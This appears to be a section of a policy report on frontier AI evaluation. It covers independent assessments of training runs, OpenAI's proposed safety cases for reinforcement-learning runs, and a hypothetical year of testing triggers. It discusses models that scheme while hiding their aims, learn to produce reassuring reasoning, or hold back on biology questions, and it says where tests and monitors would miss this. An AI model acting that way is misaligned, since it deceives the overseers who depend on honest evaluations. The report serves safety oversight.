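These triggers determine when a developer tests a model, but the developer still controls both the test and the evidence. Some outside evaluators have therefore proposed training-run assessments, in which an independent organisation examines how a developer made a model. These evaluators mainly worry about a model that pursues its own aims while hiding its intentions or abilities.

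They argue that such a model may be easier to catch before it is finished. Early in reinforcement learning, it may still need to write out a plan to satisfy the graders for the sake of some other goal. With practice, it may no longer need to write the plan down. By the end of training, it may know when misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and nobody may be able to follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. Supporters think this sequence is more likely than not but are very unsure. Researchers have not yet found a model that became a competent schemer in ordinary training.

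The simplest assessment would test several checkpoints from the same run. The evaluators could send their tests to the developer and receive the transcripts, or work with the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything strange. A deeper assessment would examine the training tasks, data and scoring to see whether the model was rewarded for deception.

Evaluators would also review what the developer did when something went wrong. Each fix may be reasonable on its own, but a developer that keeps adding training data whenever it sees alarming reasoning may teach the model to produce reassuring reasoning without changing the model's aims. A test of the finished model would not reveal how often the developer had done this.

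The main drawback is the risk to trade secrets. Developers can keep bulk data on their own machines and limit how much leaves, but an evaluator who learns an important algorithm cannot forget it. Supporters suggest starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints. They expect little delay to releases because the work can be done alongside training. It would still take up the developer's researchers' time, and the methods are immature. The evaluators who recommend these assessments also hope to carry them out, so they have an interest in developers accepting them.

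Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI is trying out embedded evaluators under agreements signed in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions, and will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it if they tried. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

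These assessments could help decide when to test, because a sudden change between checkpoints is a reason for a full check. They cannot replace the full check, since an honest model with no hidden aims could pass them and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to justify any frontier reinforcement-learning run with "structured safety documentation" before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

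The idea of applying safety cases to training goes back at least to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which said that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence about how the developer trains the model, how it contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the developer should:

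- check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them
- track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks the run
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thoughts
- attack its own isolated test environments with checkpoints from the run, and close any gaps
- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
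- monitor agents live, with an automatic pause if serious alerts go unanswered

According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must then write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must reply. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the developer must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. The case then works as an event trigger, because the developer has written down in advance which facts it depends on.

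In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good aspirational list, but did not think that meeting all of them would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusted listing risks one by one. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

The guidelines focus on models that misbehave, and they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. A developer that wanted to replace a fine-tuning check with a safety case would have to add evidence about what an attacker could get the model to do. The safety case would also need an expiry date, like the deployment window that Clymer and colleagues proposed, because a better elicitation method could otherwise undermine it without anyone noticing.

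Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security significantly delayed its research, and that its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

### A combined rule over one year

A hypothetical developer is about to release Model A and is still training Model B. It runs automated tests on both every week and repeats any test that shows a jump. If the jump is real, it does a full fine-tuning check. It also does one at the end of each training stage, before any release, when a model gets new tools, and when the number of employees using a model passes 500. Full checks of each model must start no more than six months apart, and a forecast can shorten that limit.

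**January.** Evaluators do a full check of Model A before its release, and it passes. They must start the next one by July.

In March, the developer lets Model A run commands on a computer. Adding this tool triggers a check, but evaluators test only hacking and autonomy. The full check is still due in July, because otherwise a series of narrow checks could postpone the biology tests indefinitely.

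In May, during reinforcement learning, Model B's weekly hacking score rises from 20% to 45% in two weeks, and a repeat test confirms the rise. A full check shows that the model needs stronger security, which the developer puts in place before training continues. The event triggers would not have caught the jump until the training stage ended.

In the same month, outside researchers publish a fine-tuning method that would make Model A much better at biology. Model A's weekly test scores don't change because the tests still use the old method, and nobody at the company treats the publication as a reason to run a new test.

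In July, the six-month limit requires a full check of Model A. The evaluators use the new method and discover the gain within about two months of the method's publication. If the researchers had published just after this check began, the developer might not have started another until January.

In September, Model B finishes its training stage and more than 500 employees begin to use it, so evaluators do another full check. They estimate that it is within a factor of two of the biology threshold. Based on a forecast that assumes the normal pace of growth, they move its next check forward from March to late November.

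In **October**, Model B learns during further training to hold back on difficult biology questions. Its weekly scores stay flat, and none of the listed events occurs. The check in late November can recover the ability only if evaluators fine-tune the model on the right kind of biology task.

In December, someone publishes a reliable jailbreak for Model A. The danger has grown, but rerunning the capability tests would give the same scores, because the evaluators already use a version without refusals. The developer needs to test its safeguards to detect the added danger.

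| Change | Weekly tests | Event triggers | Six-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain in training | Catch it if they cover the skill | Miss it until the stage ends | Catches it late |
| New tools | Miss it unless the tests use them | Catch it | Catches it late |
| Better outside fine-tuning method | Miss it | Catch it only if someone reports it | Catches it if evaluators use the method |
| Gradual growth in internal use | Miss it | Catch it if the limit is a number | Catches it only if evaluators also review access |
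| Holding back on one skill | Miss it | Miss it | Catches it if fine-tuning covers the skill |
| Published jailbreak | Miss it | Catch it only if the list includes it | Misses it without tests of safeguards |

The year includes five full checks. If each takes a month, they and the shorter check in March occupy one team for more than five months, leaving less time to improve the tests. A developer could save some of that time by not repeating the most expensive studies for every model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that trials in which people act out much of an attack may be best run periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, and the results then applied to representative models.
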